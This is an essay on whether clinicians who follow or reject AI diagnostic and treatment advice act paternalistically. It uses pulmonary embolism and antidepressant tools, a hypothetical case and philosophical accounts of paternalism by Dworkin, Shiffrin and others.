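# Following or Rejecting AI Advice in Medicine: When Clinicians Act Paternalistically

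## How AI advice enters a clinical decision

Clinical decision support is software that gives health professionals information about a particular patient while they are making a decision, such as whether a scan shows a blood clot or which antidepressant to try first. Clinicians have used such programs since the 1980s. Many newer ones rely on machine learning, in which developers fit a statistical model to the images or records of many past patients instead of writing rules by hand. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had authorised 1,430 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025. AI advice is the diagnosis, risk estimate or treatment recommendation that a software system gives a clinician about a particular patient.

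The clinician must then decide whether to follow the AI's advice. Some ethicists fear that clinicians who simply follow it will bring back paternalism, which is roughly the practice of substituting one's own judgement for another person's on a matter that is theirs to decide. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* (2023) describes the danger as a "computer knows best" model of care. Rejecting the advice might also wrong the patient, and a clinician who follows or rejects it carelessly may be guilty of something other than paternalism, such as negligence. Distinguishing these wrongs requires knowing what the software delivers and what the patient is entitled to decide.

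### What the software delivers

Some AI systems report a finding, such as a pulmonary embolism, which is a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lung. Radiologists sometimes find these clots by accident on scans ordered for another reason, and one large hospital introduced a commercial AI tool to help detect them. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* (2026) compares the last four months of 2022, before the tool was introduced, with the same months of 2023. The detection rate for clots found by accident rose from 0.35% of scans to 0.63%, and the rate for those in the smaller, segmental arteries rose from 0.08% to 0.42%. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effect of other changes at the hospital. Still, if tools like this work as intended, doctors will have to make decisions about more small clots, and the treatment of the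 smallest ones is disputed.

Other systems give a probability or a list of options. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance on which programs count as medical devices, includes examples of both. One program estimates a patient's risk of death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. Another produces a prioritised list of treatments for a patient diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

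PETRUSHKA, a web-based tool for choosing an antidepressant, produces such a list. *Extending the Impact of Mood Disorder Care Through Treatment Optimization and Accessibility* (2025) reports that its developers started from 130 randomised trials with over 40,000 participants and the health records of more than 25 million primary care patients in England. The patient ranks the side effects she most wants to avoid, and the algorithm combines her ranking with its predictions. *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* (2025) explains that the tool then generates a personalised ranking of drugs for clinician and patient to discuss before they choose. The University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026) reports that, in a trial with more than 500 adults in Brazil, Canada and the UK, patients in the PETRUSHKA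 group were around 40% less likely than patients in usual care to stop their antidepressant within eight weeks. The trial was not double-blind and a large amount of its data was missing, so the figure deserves some caution.

Diagnoses and treatment recommendations have to be judged by different standards. Better evidence could in principle settle whether a patient has a clot in an artery, regardless of what she cares about. But whether she should take a blood thinner depends both on how likely the drug is to help or harm her and on how much each of those outcomes matters to her. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) make the related point in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* that the notion of accuracy applies less well to a system's treatment recommendations than to its diagnoses.

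Even detection involves a value judgement, because every detector trades missed clots against false alarms. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* (2026) reports a test of a commercial clot detector at three centres. The software alone missed 7 clots and raised 36 false alarms, while radiologists alone missed 17 and raised 12. The radiologists made fewer errors in total, but the software did better if a missed clot is more than 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm. Value judgements matter much more in treatment recommendations. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* claims that most algorithms recommend whatever maximises life expectancy, while a given patient may prefer the treatment that minimises pain.

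### Who decides what

Formally, the software only advises. Under the FDA guidance, decision support software avoids regulation as a device only if, among other conditions, its makers intend it to inform the clinician's judgement, not to replace or direct it. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* distinguishes conventional systems, which give the physician a statement to consider, from fully automated systems, which take over part of the decision. Full automation remains unusual, and *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (2026) finds few clinical scenarios in which AI would act without a clinician. Ordinarily, then, the system advises, the clinician decides what to propose, and the patient agrees or refuses.

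Informed consent gives the patient this last word. The doctor must explain the options and their risks, and may go ahead only if the patient agrees. *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992) recounts that American law used a physician-based standard of consent until the 1970s. In the Canterbury case of 1972, the court moved the standard toward the patient, holding that it is "the prerogative of the patient, not the physician" to determine where her interests lie. The rule rests on patient autonomy, a person's authority over what happens to her own body and life. In Europe, Article 5 of the Oviedo Convention, a treaty on human rights and biomedicine, requires informed consent. The convention's explanatory report adds that the patient should have objective information and be under no pressure from anyone.

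Consent determines who makes the final decision but leaves open how doctor and patient should reach it. Emanuel and Emanuel describe four models of how they might do so. Their example is a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer that has not spread. She has recently divorced and gone back to work, and studies conflict on whether chemotherapy would help her.

In the paternalistic model, the doctor acts as the patient's guardian, assuming that they share objective criteria for what is best. He tells the woman with breast cancer that a few months of hardship are worth the potential extra years. In the informative model, the doctor supplies facts and leaves the choice to the patient, assuming that her values are fixed and that she knows them. He goes through the survival figures and the conflicting studies, and offers more information if she wants it. In the interpretive model, the doctor helps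 the patient work out what she values and which treatment fits. He gathers that she has too much to rebuild in her life to spend months on treatment of questionable benefit, and suggests radiotherapy without chemotherapy. In the deliberative model, the doctor also argues, without coercion, that some health-related values are worthier than others. He recommends that she join a clinical trial, partly because it would help women with breast cancer in the future.

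In all four conversations the medical facts are the same, but the advice about chemotherapy differs. The Council of Europe's *Theoretical framework of the doctor-patient relationship* describes the paternalistic model as prone to violating the Oviedo consent rule. It also raises doubts about the deliberative model, since persuasion may count as pressure.

In shared decision-making, the clinician brings medical knowledge, the patient brings values, and they choose together. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the person-centred, doctor-patient relationship* (2023), citing Elwyn and colleagues, says this model of care rests on accepting that self-determination is a good. In *What is Clinical Medicine?* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe reviews the standard objections to dividing facts from values in this way: physicians cannot avoid making value judgements,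 and patients do not always have fixed, known values and sometimes make choices that frustrate the ones they have. AI advice further complicates the division because a treatment recommendation reaches the doctor as medical information, along with the scan and the blood results, but depends partly on value judgements that shared decision-making leaves to the patient.

### A small clot and a risk of bleeding

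Pozzi and colleagues worked with clinical experts to construct an example case. A 75-year-old patient with a history of gastrointestinal bleeding and chronic kidney disease arrives at the emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A CT scan shows a small pulmonary embolism in a subsegmental artery. The usual treatment is an anticoagulant, or blood thinner, which prevents clots from growing and new ones from forming but makes bleeding more likely. Untreated acute pulmonary embolism can kill up to 30% of patients, but clots this small may not need treatment, especially in someone at high risk of bleeding. The evidence is mixed, and the guidelines leave the choice to the physician.

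The hospital uses a hypothetical AI system called PE-TER. Pozzi and colleagues invented it because they know of no existing AI system that advises on treatment once doctors have diagnosed an embolism. They assume that PE-TER performs about as well as human clinicians and has been in routine use for over five years. PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulant. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, prefers to monitor the patient closely without giving the drug. The patient is stable and has told her of worries about anticoagulants after bad experiences with them.

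The table uses invented numbers, not clinical estimates, to illustrate what they disagree about. The weight w means that a further clot is w times as bad as a major bleed. The last column gives the expected harm per 100 patients, measured in major bleeds.

| Option | Risk of a further clot | Risk of a major bleed | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 4% | 1% | 4w + 1 |
| Full dose | 1% | 6% | w + 6 |

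Full dose does less harm when w + 6 is less than 4w + 1, which is when w is greater than about 1.67. Compared with monitoring, giving the full dose to 100 such patients prevents three clots and causes five more bleeds. Someone who thinks a clot and a bleed are equally bad (w = 1) gets a total of 5 for monitoring and 7 for full dose, and should choose monitoring. For someone who thinks a clot is three times as bad as a bleed (w = 3), the totals are 13 and 9, so they should choose full dose.

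More data about clots and bleeds cannot determine w. Yet anyone who accepts these probabilities is relying on a w above 1.67 if they recommend full dose, and below 1.67 if they recommend monitoring. They may do so without ever stating a number. If PE-TER's developers had trained it to pick the treatment after which similar patients lived longest, that target would have implied one weight, and Dr Parker's caution about bleeding implies another. Pozzi and colleagues observe that both recommendations can be seen as risk-averse, since full dose guards against the clot and monitoring guards against the bleed. Either weight may differ from the patient's. The patient's worry about anticoagulants hints at a low w, but the patient might think differently after hearing what another clot could do.

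The doctor and the system may also disagree about the probabilities. Suppose Dr Parker believes that, with this patient's history, the risk of a major bleed on full dose is 9% rather than 6%. The threshold then rises from 1.67 to about 2.67, so for a patient whose w is 2, the better option changes from full dose to monitoring. Discussing values won't show which risk estimate is right. The calculation is also crude, because it treats all clots as equally bad and all bleeds as equally bad, and leaves out the short course of anticoagulant that Dr Parker could also offer.

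### Two checks on the advice

Deference means adopting the AI advice as one's own conclusion because the system gave it. Rejection means setting the advice aside and acting on another judgement; many authors call this overruling or overriding. Either can be the right response, as Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge in arguing against a standard protocol for disagreements between clinicians and AI. Deference or rejection is uncritical when the clinician asks neither whether the advice is reliable for this patient nor whether it fits what this patient values.

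A model can score well on average and still be unreliable for this patient. *Artificial intelligence, ethics, and hospital medicine* (2024) states that the probability of an answer being the best one for a single patient depends on the quality of the underlying data and on how closely the patient resembles the people in it. Dr Parker would want to know how many of the patients behind PE-TER's model had bled before or had failing kidneys. The FDA recommends that makers describe their data and validation studies so that clinicians can judge this, and that the software flag missing or unexpected inputs. It also acknowledges that clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation in critical, time-sensitive decisions, which is a problem for an emergency department.

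The check also applies to negative results. The detection tool in *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* had a sensitivity of 65.6%, so it missed about a third of the incidental clots on the scans it analysed, and it did not analyse 21.3% of the eligible scans. A second look can also reduce errors. At the three centres that tested the other clot detector, radiologists and software together made 7 errors, compared with 29 for the radiologists alone and 43 for the software alone.

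Clinicians have to talk to the patient to find out whether the advice fits the patient's values, because knowing what the developers trained the system to maximise is not enough. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* (2024) gives the example of Alice, who would accept chemotherapy if it let her live to see her granddaughter born. An algorithm trained to maximise life-years might recommend palliative care if chemotherapy was not expected to give her enough time, even though its target seems to match her values. Her doctor could not tell from the target alone whether to follow the recommendation. PETRUSHKA partly addresses this by asking patients to rank side effects during the consultation, but it mainly covers common, non-serious ones, and a patient may care about other things.

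A clinician who makes only one of the two checks can still go wrong, even though she is not uncritical in this sense. Dr Parker might establish that PE-TER's estimates hold for elderly patients with kidney disease but never ask how this patient feels about a bleed. Or she might ask, get a clear answer, and apply it to an estimate of bleeding risk that is far too low. She would be uncritical if she prescribed the full dose merely because PE-TER recommended it. She would be just as uncritical if she dismissed the recommendation because it came from a computer and ordered monitoring out of habit, even if the patient turned out to want monitoring.

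## What paternalism is and when it is objectionable

A clinician who prescribes a full dose of anticoagulant merely because PE-TER recommended it has been careless. Whether she has also been paternalistic depends on how paternalism is defined, which philosophers disagree about. Gerald Dworkin defines it as interfering with a person for her own good, while Seana Shiffrin defines it as taking over a matter that belongs to someone else because one thinks one's own judgement is better.

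### Dworkin's and Shiffrin's accounts

Dworkin's best-known definition dates from 1972. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) quotes it: paternalism is an "interference with a person's liberty of action", justified only by the good of "the person being coerced". Doctors rarely coerce anyone, and Dworkin's later analysis, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, suits medicine better. On this analysis, one person acts paternalistically towards another, by doing or omitting something, when three conditions hold:

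1. The act or omission interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The other person has not consented to it.
3. The agent does it only because he believes it will improve her welfare, or in some other way promote her interests, values or good.

Dworkin's clear cases of interference include lying and withholding information that the person has a right to have, so a doctor can meet the first condition just by not mentioning a reasonable alternative. He can meet the second without acting against the patient's will, because a patient who doesn't know that something was left out has neither agreed nor refused. The word "only" makes the third condition demanding, and Dworkin himself wonders whether it is too strong. A doctor might hide a bad prognosis both to spare the patient distress and to avoid an awkward conversation. On a strict reading of the definition, that would not be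 paternalistic. It seems more sensible to ask whether concern for the patient was his overriding reason.

Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, quotes a rival definition from Shiffrin (2000). On this definition, A acts paternalistically towards B if four conditions hold: A aims to affect B or her "sphere of legitimate agency"; A substitutes his judgement or agency for hers; the matter concerns B's own interests or something else legitimately within her control; and A does this on the ground that his judgement or agency is, or probably is, in some respect superior to hers.

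Shiffrin does not require a paternalist to be trying to benefit the person whose decision they take over. Suppose a patient plans to tell her adult son about her cancer herself, next week. Her doctor thinks he would handle the conversation better and phones the son that evening, for the son's sake. This does not meet Dworkin's third condition, because the doctor was not trying to benefit the patient. It meets all of Shiffrin's conditions, because how to tell her son was the patient's business and the doctor took it over, thinking he would do it better. He also broke a confidence, which is wrong whether or not it is paternalistic. Shiffrin's definition is narrower than Dworkin's in one respect. She holds that we can be paternalistic only towards competent adults, by treating them like children, whereas Dworkin's examples include blood transfusions for minors whose religion forbids them.

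The definitions also differ in how much moral judgement they contain. Saying that something lies "legitimately" within B's control already implies that B has some right over it. Dworkin would rather define paternalism in neutral terms where possible, and Groll sees the appeal of this because people who disagree about whether paternalism is ever permissible need a shared idea of what they are arguing about. Groll also describes a case that is difficult for definitions like Shiffrin's. Fatima is losing her hearing, and her friend Rob hides his own car keys to stop her driving to a very loud concert. Fatima has no right to Rob's car, yet many people would call this paternalistic. A doctor who refuses to prescribe a sleeping pill because he thinks the patient is better off without it is in much the same position as Rob.

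Dworkin accepts, though, that his own definition is not purely descriptive, because whether withholding information counts as interference depends on whether the person has a right to it. So on his account or Shiffrin's, anyone who accuses a doctor of paternalism has to say what the patient was entitled to know or decide. A workable definition for medicine keeps Shiffrin's idea of substituted judgement and adds Dworkin's point that paternalists typically act for the other person's own good and without her consent.

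### Soft and hard paternalism

The philosopher Joel Feinberg introduced the distinction between soft and hard paternalism that most later writers use. Soft paternalism means acting for someone whose capacity or information is impaired, while hard paternalism means overriding a competent, informed person. In the standard example, from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and a bystander who shares no language with him pulls him back. This is soft paternalism because the man may not know about the damage. If he knows and wants to cross anyway, holding him back is hard paternalism.

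*Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) draws the line in the same place for patients. Other authors use the words differently, which causes confusion. Cass Sunstein, co-inventor of the "nudge", calls paternalism soft when it leaves people free to choose. A doctor who presents anticoagulation as the normal course and mentions monitoring as something the patient could ask for is a soft paternalist in Sunstein's sense, even if the patient is competent.

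Paternalism can also be weak or strong, though *Ethics of AI in Medicine* uses "weak" to mean "soft". For Dworkin, a weak paternalist interferes only with the means people choose, when those means are likely to defeat their own ends. He would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet if she prefers safety to convenience. A strong paternalist would also make her wear one if she prefers the wind in her hair, because he thinks that preference is mistaken.

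The disagreement about the small clot fits neither description well, because patient and doctor may differ only in the value weight, meaning how much a clot counts against a bleed. The philosopher Davies discusses disagreements of this kind, in which both sides share an end and agree on the best means to it, but one thinks the end is not worth the risk. In the clot case, the patient has made no factual mistake for the doctor to correct, so overriding her is hard paternalism, even if classing the disagreement as one about means makes it seem fairly harmless. Overriding her would be soft paternalism if she had refused the drug because she confused it with one she is allergic to.

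### Controlling what a person knows

A doctor can also interfere by controlling what information a patient receives. Philosophers call this epistemic paternalism when the aim is to improve the patient's beliefs. Alvin Goldman started the debate in 1991 when he claimed that someone who controls the evidence another person gets on a question may sometimes withhold part of it, if doing so makes that person more likely to believe the truth. Judges do this when they exclude evidence that jurors would probably weigh badly.

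*Epistemic Paternalism* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2013) defends interfering with people's inquiries on the ground that we overestimate our own reasoning. We can see why other people should take advice and rely on aids, but we tend not to see why we should. If so, waiting for people to ask for help with their reasoning will often fail. The argument has some force for patients, but doctors also overestimate their own reasoning, including when they decide what a patient can cope with hearing.

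In *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, Jackson extends Goldman's idea beyond withholding evidence. It could also include a doctor telling a patient a diagnosis she had asked not to hear, or presenting the facts about two treatments in the order most likely to lead her to a sound view. Jackson also changes the consent condition. Ahlstrom-Vij requires only that the interferer does not consult the person, but overriding her refusal after consulting her still looks like paternalism.

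Jackson, however, doubts that pure epistemic paternalism is common. The judge wants the jury to believe the truth mainly so that the guilty are convicted and the innocent go free. Doctors, similarly, rarely care about a patient's beliefs apart from what she will do or feel as a result. Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, turns this into a dilemma for defenders of epistemic paternalism. If better beliefs matter because they improve a person's life, then epistemic paternalism is just ordinary paternalism and needs the same justification. If they matter for their own sake, its defenders have to explain how that kind of value could justify interfering with anyone.

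Joshi (2025) raises a more practical objection in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*. Pieces of evidence interact, so improving someone's view of one question can distort her view of others. For example, a doctor might leave out an AI system's estimate of the risk of another clot because he expects the patient to fixate on the number. She may come away with a more balanced view of her treatment, but she may also conclude that nobody thinks another clot is likely, and ignore the breathlessness she feels the following week. Joshi concludes that anyone who interferes must be exceptionally well placed to know what the effects will be, and few people are.

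### What is wrong with it

One objection to paternalism is that it is disrespectful. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, develops this objection, building on Shiffrin and others. In his view, the paternalist treats someone as inferior to himself with respect to a choice, and acts on that by putting his own judgement between hers and what she does. Rational persuasion is usually acceptable because a doctor who gives his patient reasons leaves the decision to her, even if he hopes she will change her mind.

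Groll argues that paternalism is objectionable because competent people have a right to be the only ones who act solely, or overridingly, for their own good. Other people need authorisation to do so. Birthday presents and surprise parties seem to violate this right, but Groll replies that we normally presume the recipient would welcome them, and that a present does become objectionable when the giver doesn't care whether it is wanted. In medicine, a narrower right against other people taking over one's own decisions would probably support the same objection and be easier to defend.

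A second objection is that the paternalist is likely to be wrong about what is good for the person. Pope, in a dissertation that nonetheless defends hard paternalism, lists this as the "best judge argument", which holds that the person herself is the best judge of her interests. Thoma (2020), in *Wellbeing and Human Development*, observes that one can accept this kind of humility without believing that whatever a person wants is good for her, because it is enough that others are usually worse placed to know. The objection is especially strong when the question is how much different outcomes matter to the person. A doctor may know much more than the patient about how often anticoagulants cause bleeding and still have little idea how she would feel about another bleed after the last one.

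This second objection depends on the facts. If someone built a program that predicted patients' considered preferences better than the patients themselves could, the best judge argument would be much weaker. Cholbi's objection would still apply, because he thinks respect requires us to defer to people even when they reason imperfectly.

Finally, the patient loses control. Mill held that a person's own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", and Feinberg that a person's life "belongs to him and to no one else". If deciding for oneself is part of a good life, a patient can lose something even when the doctor picks the treatment she would have chosen herself. Unlike disrespect, this loss does not depend on the doctor's attitude. A patient loses as much control when her doctor forgets to mention an alternative as when the doctor conceals it for her own good.

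### What can justify it

Hardly anyone concludes from these objections that paternalism is always wrong. Cholbi thinks that an act's being paternalistic is a powerful but not decisive reason against it, and that the weight of this reason varies with how the act engages the other person's agency. Someone who wants a friend to be more frugal might refuse birthday presents from her, or might secretly disable the advertisements on her computer. Both acts have the same aim, but the secret one is worse.

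Incapacity is the least controversial justification for paternalism. A delirious patient who pulls out her drip is not exercising the judgement that objections to paternalism are meant to protect. But incapacity justifies only as much interference as the impairment requires. On Feinberg's view, we may step in to supply information or point out a defect in someone's reasoning, but if she then makes a voluntary choice, we must respect it. So if a patient misunderstands what an anticoagulant does, her doctor may delay the decision to explain it, but he may not keep explaining until she agrees with him.

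The same reasoning applies in emergencies, when there is no time to ask the patient. If a large clot has left a patient unconscious, her doctors can only guess what she would want, and most people would want to live. That justification ends once she wakes up, and later decisions about the drug are hers again.

According to Dworkin and Cholbi, an act is not paternalistic if the person has consented to it beforehand. A patient who says "I'd rather you decided" has authorised her doctor to use his judgement, and one who asks not to hear her odds has authorised him to withhold them. It can be unclear what such permission covers. A patient who trusts her doctor's judgement may not have known that he would simply adopt a program's judgement.

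Some interferences are also too small to matter much. A nurse who insists on wheeling a patient to the hospital door, when the patient would rather walk, overrides a competent adult for her own good. The patient may be annoyed, but it would be odd to say the nurse had seriously wronged her.

It is hard to say whether serious interference with a competent, informed adult is ever permissible. Some philosophers think it is, and their case is better than the bad reputation of the word "paternalism" suggests. Dworkin argues, against Mill, that such interference is permissible in a significant range of cases. One reason is that interference can protect free choice itself, which is why Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery. Another is that reasonable people might agree in advance to certain restrictions. We know that we give too little weight to distant benefits, so we might accept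 being made to wear seat belts as insurance against our own lapses.

In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Arneson (2005) argues that the principled arguments against hard paternalism fail even if people have a right to self-determination. He points out that Feinberg, the best-known opponent of hard paternalism, allows a government to tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking. If protecting smokers from themselves can justify a tax, opponents need to explain why it could never justify anything stronger. Pope quotes the medical ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who hold that beneficence sometimes justifies "restricting autonomous actions".

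A competent, well-informed man with pneumonia might refuse a week of antibiotics because he dislikes taking tablets, even though he will probably die without them. An opponent of hard paternalism says that his doctors may argue with him, ask again tomorrow and offer an injection, but may not secretly add the drug to his drip. A defender replies that one small deception would give him decades of further choices. The law of consent supports the opponent, and a hospital that permitted such deceptions would struggle to keep people's trust, but the defender is not obviously wrong about this man.

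The defender's case depends on the harm being grave, the benefit of treatment being nearly certain, and the patient refusing for a reason that hardly anyone would endorse on reflection. None of this is true of Dr Parker's patient with the small clot. The benefit of treating her is uncertain, and her history of bleeding is a sensible reason to hesitate. Even someone who would treat the man with pneumonia against his will has little reason to override her.

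### Four clinicians

Suppose four clinicians each have a competent, stable patient like Dr Parker's. In each case, PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulant, and close monitoring is a reasonable alternative.

Dr Ames believes that PE-TER, which its developers trained on more cases than any doctor could see, identifies what is best for the patient, and she sees no point in unsettling the patient with alternatives. Dr Burke has a full waiting room and follows the recommendation on the screen. Dr Cole suspects that monitoring would suit the patient better, but worries about being sued if she departs from the recommendation and another clot forms. All three tell the patient she needs a blood thinner without mentioning monitoring, and the patient agrees. Dr Dunn prefers monitoring and proposes it, but doesn't mention PE-TER's recommendation because the patient is anxious and would lie awake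 over it.

Neither Dworkin nor Shiffrin wrote with such software in mind, so these verdicts are applications of their accounts.

| Clinician | Dworkin's account | Shiffrin's account | Other wrongs that may fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Ames: thinks the AI knows best | Paternalist | Paternalist | Negligence, abdication |
| Dr Burke: in a hurry | Not a paternalist | Not a paternalist | Negligence |
| Dr Cole: afraid of being sued | Not a paternalist | Only if she also distrusts the patient's judgement | Abdication |
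| Dr Dunn: hides the advice to prevent worry | Paternalist, if the patient has a right to the information | Paternalist, if it is for the patient to decide what she hears | Deception |

Dr Ames meets all of Dworkin's conditions. She withholds an option that the patient has a right to hear about, and does so for the patient's good. The patient agreed to the drug but not to having her options narrowed. Shiffrin's definition has to be read a little more broadly to fit, because it refers to someone who thinks her own judgement superior, and Dr Ames is relying on PE-TER's output. But she has judged that the patient would choose worse than the program, and has acted on that judgement in the patient's place.

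Her faith in the software would not by itself make her paternalistic. If she had described both options, explained why she trusted the recommendation and left the decision to the patient, Cholbi would say that she had only offered reasons. *Paternalistic persuasion* explores the stricter possibility that an act is paternalistic when its motive comes from viewing oneself as superior. A doctor could then be paternalistic without restricting anyone's freedom, and perhaps even while persuading. That seems too strict for ordinary recommendations, since patients consult doctors because doctors know more about medicine.

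Dr Burke's silence about monitoring interferes with the patient's autonomy, but it does not meet Dworkin's third condition, which concerns the reason for the interference. She prescribed the drug to help the patient, but she was silent because she was short of time. She also did not compare her judgement with the patient's and find her own superior, as Shiffrin requires. *Internal and External Paternalism* gives a broad definition that covers acts done "with indifference" to a person's values, but it too requires that the interference be for the person's good.

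However, a clinician in a hurry may also be acting on a low opinion of the patient's judgement without noticing it. Cholbi compares paternalism to cruelty, which people can commit without realising it, though Jackson thinks accidental paternalism is impossible. If Dr Burke would have found two more minutes for a patient who was a retired surgeon, then lack of time does not fully explain her silence.

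Dr Cole will usually not count as a paternalist for Shiffrin, who doesn't require a benevolent motive but does require a belief in one's own superior judgement. Dr Cole may even think that the patient would choose well, and deny her the choice anyway to protect herself. But if she thinks, "This woman will choose badly and then blame me," she takes over the decision because she distrusts the patient's judgement, though for her own benefit. Shiffrin can call that paternalism, but Dworkin can't, because he requires a benevolent motive.

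Dr Dunn resembles the doctor in one of Dworkin's examples, who falsely tells a patient that he does not have a fatal disease. Dworkin notes that such a doctor wants to change the patient's mood, not any particular choice, and is unsure what the lie interferes with. But here the recommendation also bears on a choice, since the patient might have wanted to know that there was a case for the drug. The verdict on Dr Dunn depends on whether the patient has a right to hear about the AI advice, which is a separate question. Dr Dunn is not an epistemic paternalist, because she leaves the patient knowing less in order to keep her calm. She would be one if she had withheld PE-TER's figures because she expected the patient to misread them.

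### Negligence, abdication, deception and epistemic injustice

According to *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, a wide range of publications mention algorithmic paternalism but few analyse it in any depth. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) distinguish unjustified paternalism from other ways AI systems can fail people, including coercion, deception, exploitation and domination. Clinicians who use AI advice need a slightly different list of failures.

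Negligence is a failure to take the care one owes. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* explains it partly through culpable ignorance, the ignorance of someone who should have known better. It holds that doctors are blameworthy if they do not properly evaluate an AI system's performance, do not tell the patient about its risks, benefits and alternatives, or apply it inappropriately. Doctors can fail in these ways whatever they think of the patient's judgement, so negligence describes Dr Burke well. It can also describe Dr Ames, despite her good intentions, if she never asked whether PE-TER's estimates hold for elderly patients who have bled before.

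A clinician abdicates responsibility when she lets someone or something else make a judgement that it is her job to make. Dr Cole does this knowingly, since she has a view about the patient and suppresses it. A clinician can abdicate responsibility and also act paternalistically, even though paternalism involves taking on too many decisions and abdication too few. Dr Ames does both, because she takes the decision away from the patient and then leaves it to the software.

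Dr Dunn's conduct is deceptive if she means the patient to believe something false, for instance that nothing in the patient's results pointed towards the drug. As Dworkin notes, people can deceive without lying, by saying something true but misleading or by saying nothing. Many paternalistic acts are also deceptive, and Cholbi admits that it is then hard to tell how much of the wrong comes from the paternalism and how much from the deception. Deception can also occur without paternalism, as when a doctor conceals AI advice because it shows that his own earlier diagnosis was wrong, with no thought for his patient's good.

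Epistemic injustice here means giving a person's word too little credit because of prejudice. Suppose the patient says that she bled heavily the last time she took anticoagulants, but the doctor assumes she is confused because she is old and has a strong accent, so he trusts the program's lower estimate. He wrongs her as a source of information about her own history. This is different from making a decision for her, since he could still leave the final choice to her. Doubting her because the hospital's records contradicted her would not be an injustice. But the prejudice can easily lead to paternalism, since a doctor who thinks a patient cannot report her own history correctly is unlikely to think she can weigh the risks of treatment.

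The right label matters because the remedies differ. More time with each patient might fix Dr Burke's fault but would not fix Dr Ames's. Anyone who accuses a clinician of paternalism should therefore be able to answer four questions.

- **Whose judgement did she replace?** If she let the software's reading of a scan replace only her own reading, she has not yet taken anything from the patient.
- **On what matter?** Whether there is a clot is not for the patient to decide, but whether to accept a higher risk of bleeding is.
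- **For what reason?** Dr Ames, Dr Burke and Dr Cole say the same thing to the same kind of patient, and their reasons alone distinguish them.
- **With what consent?** A patient may have agreed to a drug without agreeing that somebody else should choose it for her.

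## How weighing AI advice differs from ordinary clinical judgement

Clinicians let other people's judgements replace their own every day. A doctor who orders a blood count doesn't look at the cells herself, and one who refers a patient to a cardiologist usually accepts the cardiologist's opinion. Few people think this wrongs the patient. If AI advice is another source of this kind, doctors can treat it with the same mixture of trust and suspicion as everything else in the patient's file.

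### Lab results, guidelines and colleagues

The table compares three familiar sources with advice from an opaque AI system, meaning one whose users cannot find out why it produced a given output. Every entry describes the typical case and has exceptions.

| | Lab result | Guideline | Colleague's opinion | Opaque AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons the doctor can get | How the test works | The studies and the panel's argument | The colleague's own reasoning | Little beyond its past performance |
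| Ways to question it | Repeat the test | Look for exceptions in the text | Ask the colleague | Check the inputs or try another source |
| Evidence behind it | A sample from this patient | Groups of past patients | Whatever the colleague has seen or read | Past patients' data and selected data on this one |
| Who answers for it | The laboratory | The body that issued it | The colleague | The maker for the product, the clinician for its use |
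| Error rate for patients like this one | Often known | Seldom known | Seldom known | Known if somebody has tested it on them |

AI advice probably most resembles a lab result. *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare* (Hirmiz, 2024) compares it to urine drug tests, which doctors use even though they know the tests sometimes give false positives and false negatives. A doctor relies on such a test without expecting reasons for the result because somebody has measured how often the test is wrong, and she can order a different test if a result looks odd.

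Developers can count an AI system's errors too, by running it on old scans with a known diagnosis. A doctor rarely has figures that good for her colleagues. In *Black-box AI in Medicine*, a thesis defending the use of opaque systems, Mishra reports a 2019 review of medical imaging studies. When models and clinicians read the same cases, the models detected disease in 85.7% of the patients who had it, and the clinicians in 79.4%. The models also raised fewer false alarms. But the gap almost closed in a comparison of each study's best scores. Most such research also used data that hospitals had already collected, and rarely tested the models on patients from another region or a later period. Newer systems may well do better, but any such figure is an average and may not hold for a particular patient.

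The system and the doctor also have different information. Mishra's example is a model that screens for lung cancer using only a CT scan, while the doctor also knows about the patient's family history and habits. *Why care resists coding*, which discusses AI systems that talk to patients, adds that the records behind such software leave out part of the context. A laboratory or a radiologist in another building also works with partial information, but a result such as a potassium level is clearly only one input to a treatment decision. "Give a full dose of anticoagulant" reads like a conclusion that takes everything into account, even if the software had only a scan and a few entries from the record.

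The main difference between a colleague and software is that the doctor can talk to a colleague. Suppose a cardiologist advises Dr Parker to give the full dose. She can ask whether he knew that the patient had bled before, and he may change his mind or explain why he hasn't. If the patient then bleeds, he will have to account for his advice too. Kempt and Nagel (2022), whose argument Pozzi and colleagues discuss, hold that a doctor cannot share reasons or responsibility with an AI system in this way. Hirmiz quotes a clinician from an American study who found AI "very scary" because clinicians expect to take the blame whether or not they follow its guidance.

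### Epistemic authority

Some philosophers think that a good enough AI system deserves more deference than a lab test. They treat it as an epistemic authority, a source whose word gives others reason to believe it and to stop weighing their own evidence on the point. The idea that they should stop weighing their own evidence comes from the philosopher Arnon Keren (2007), who holds that an authority's word gives us a "second-order, preemptive reason" for disregarding other relevant evidence (quoted in Pozzi and colleagues).

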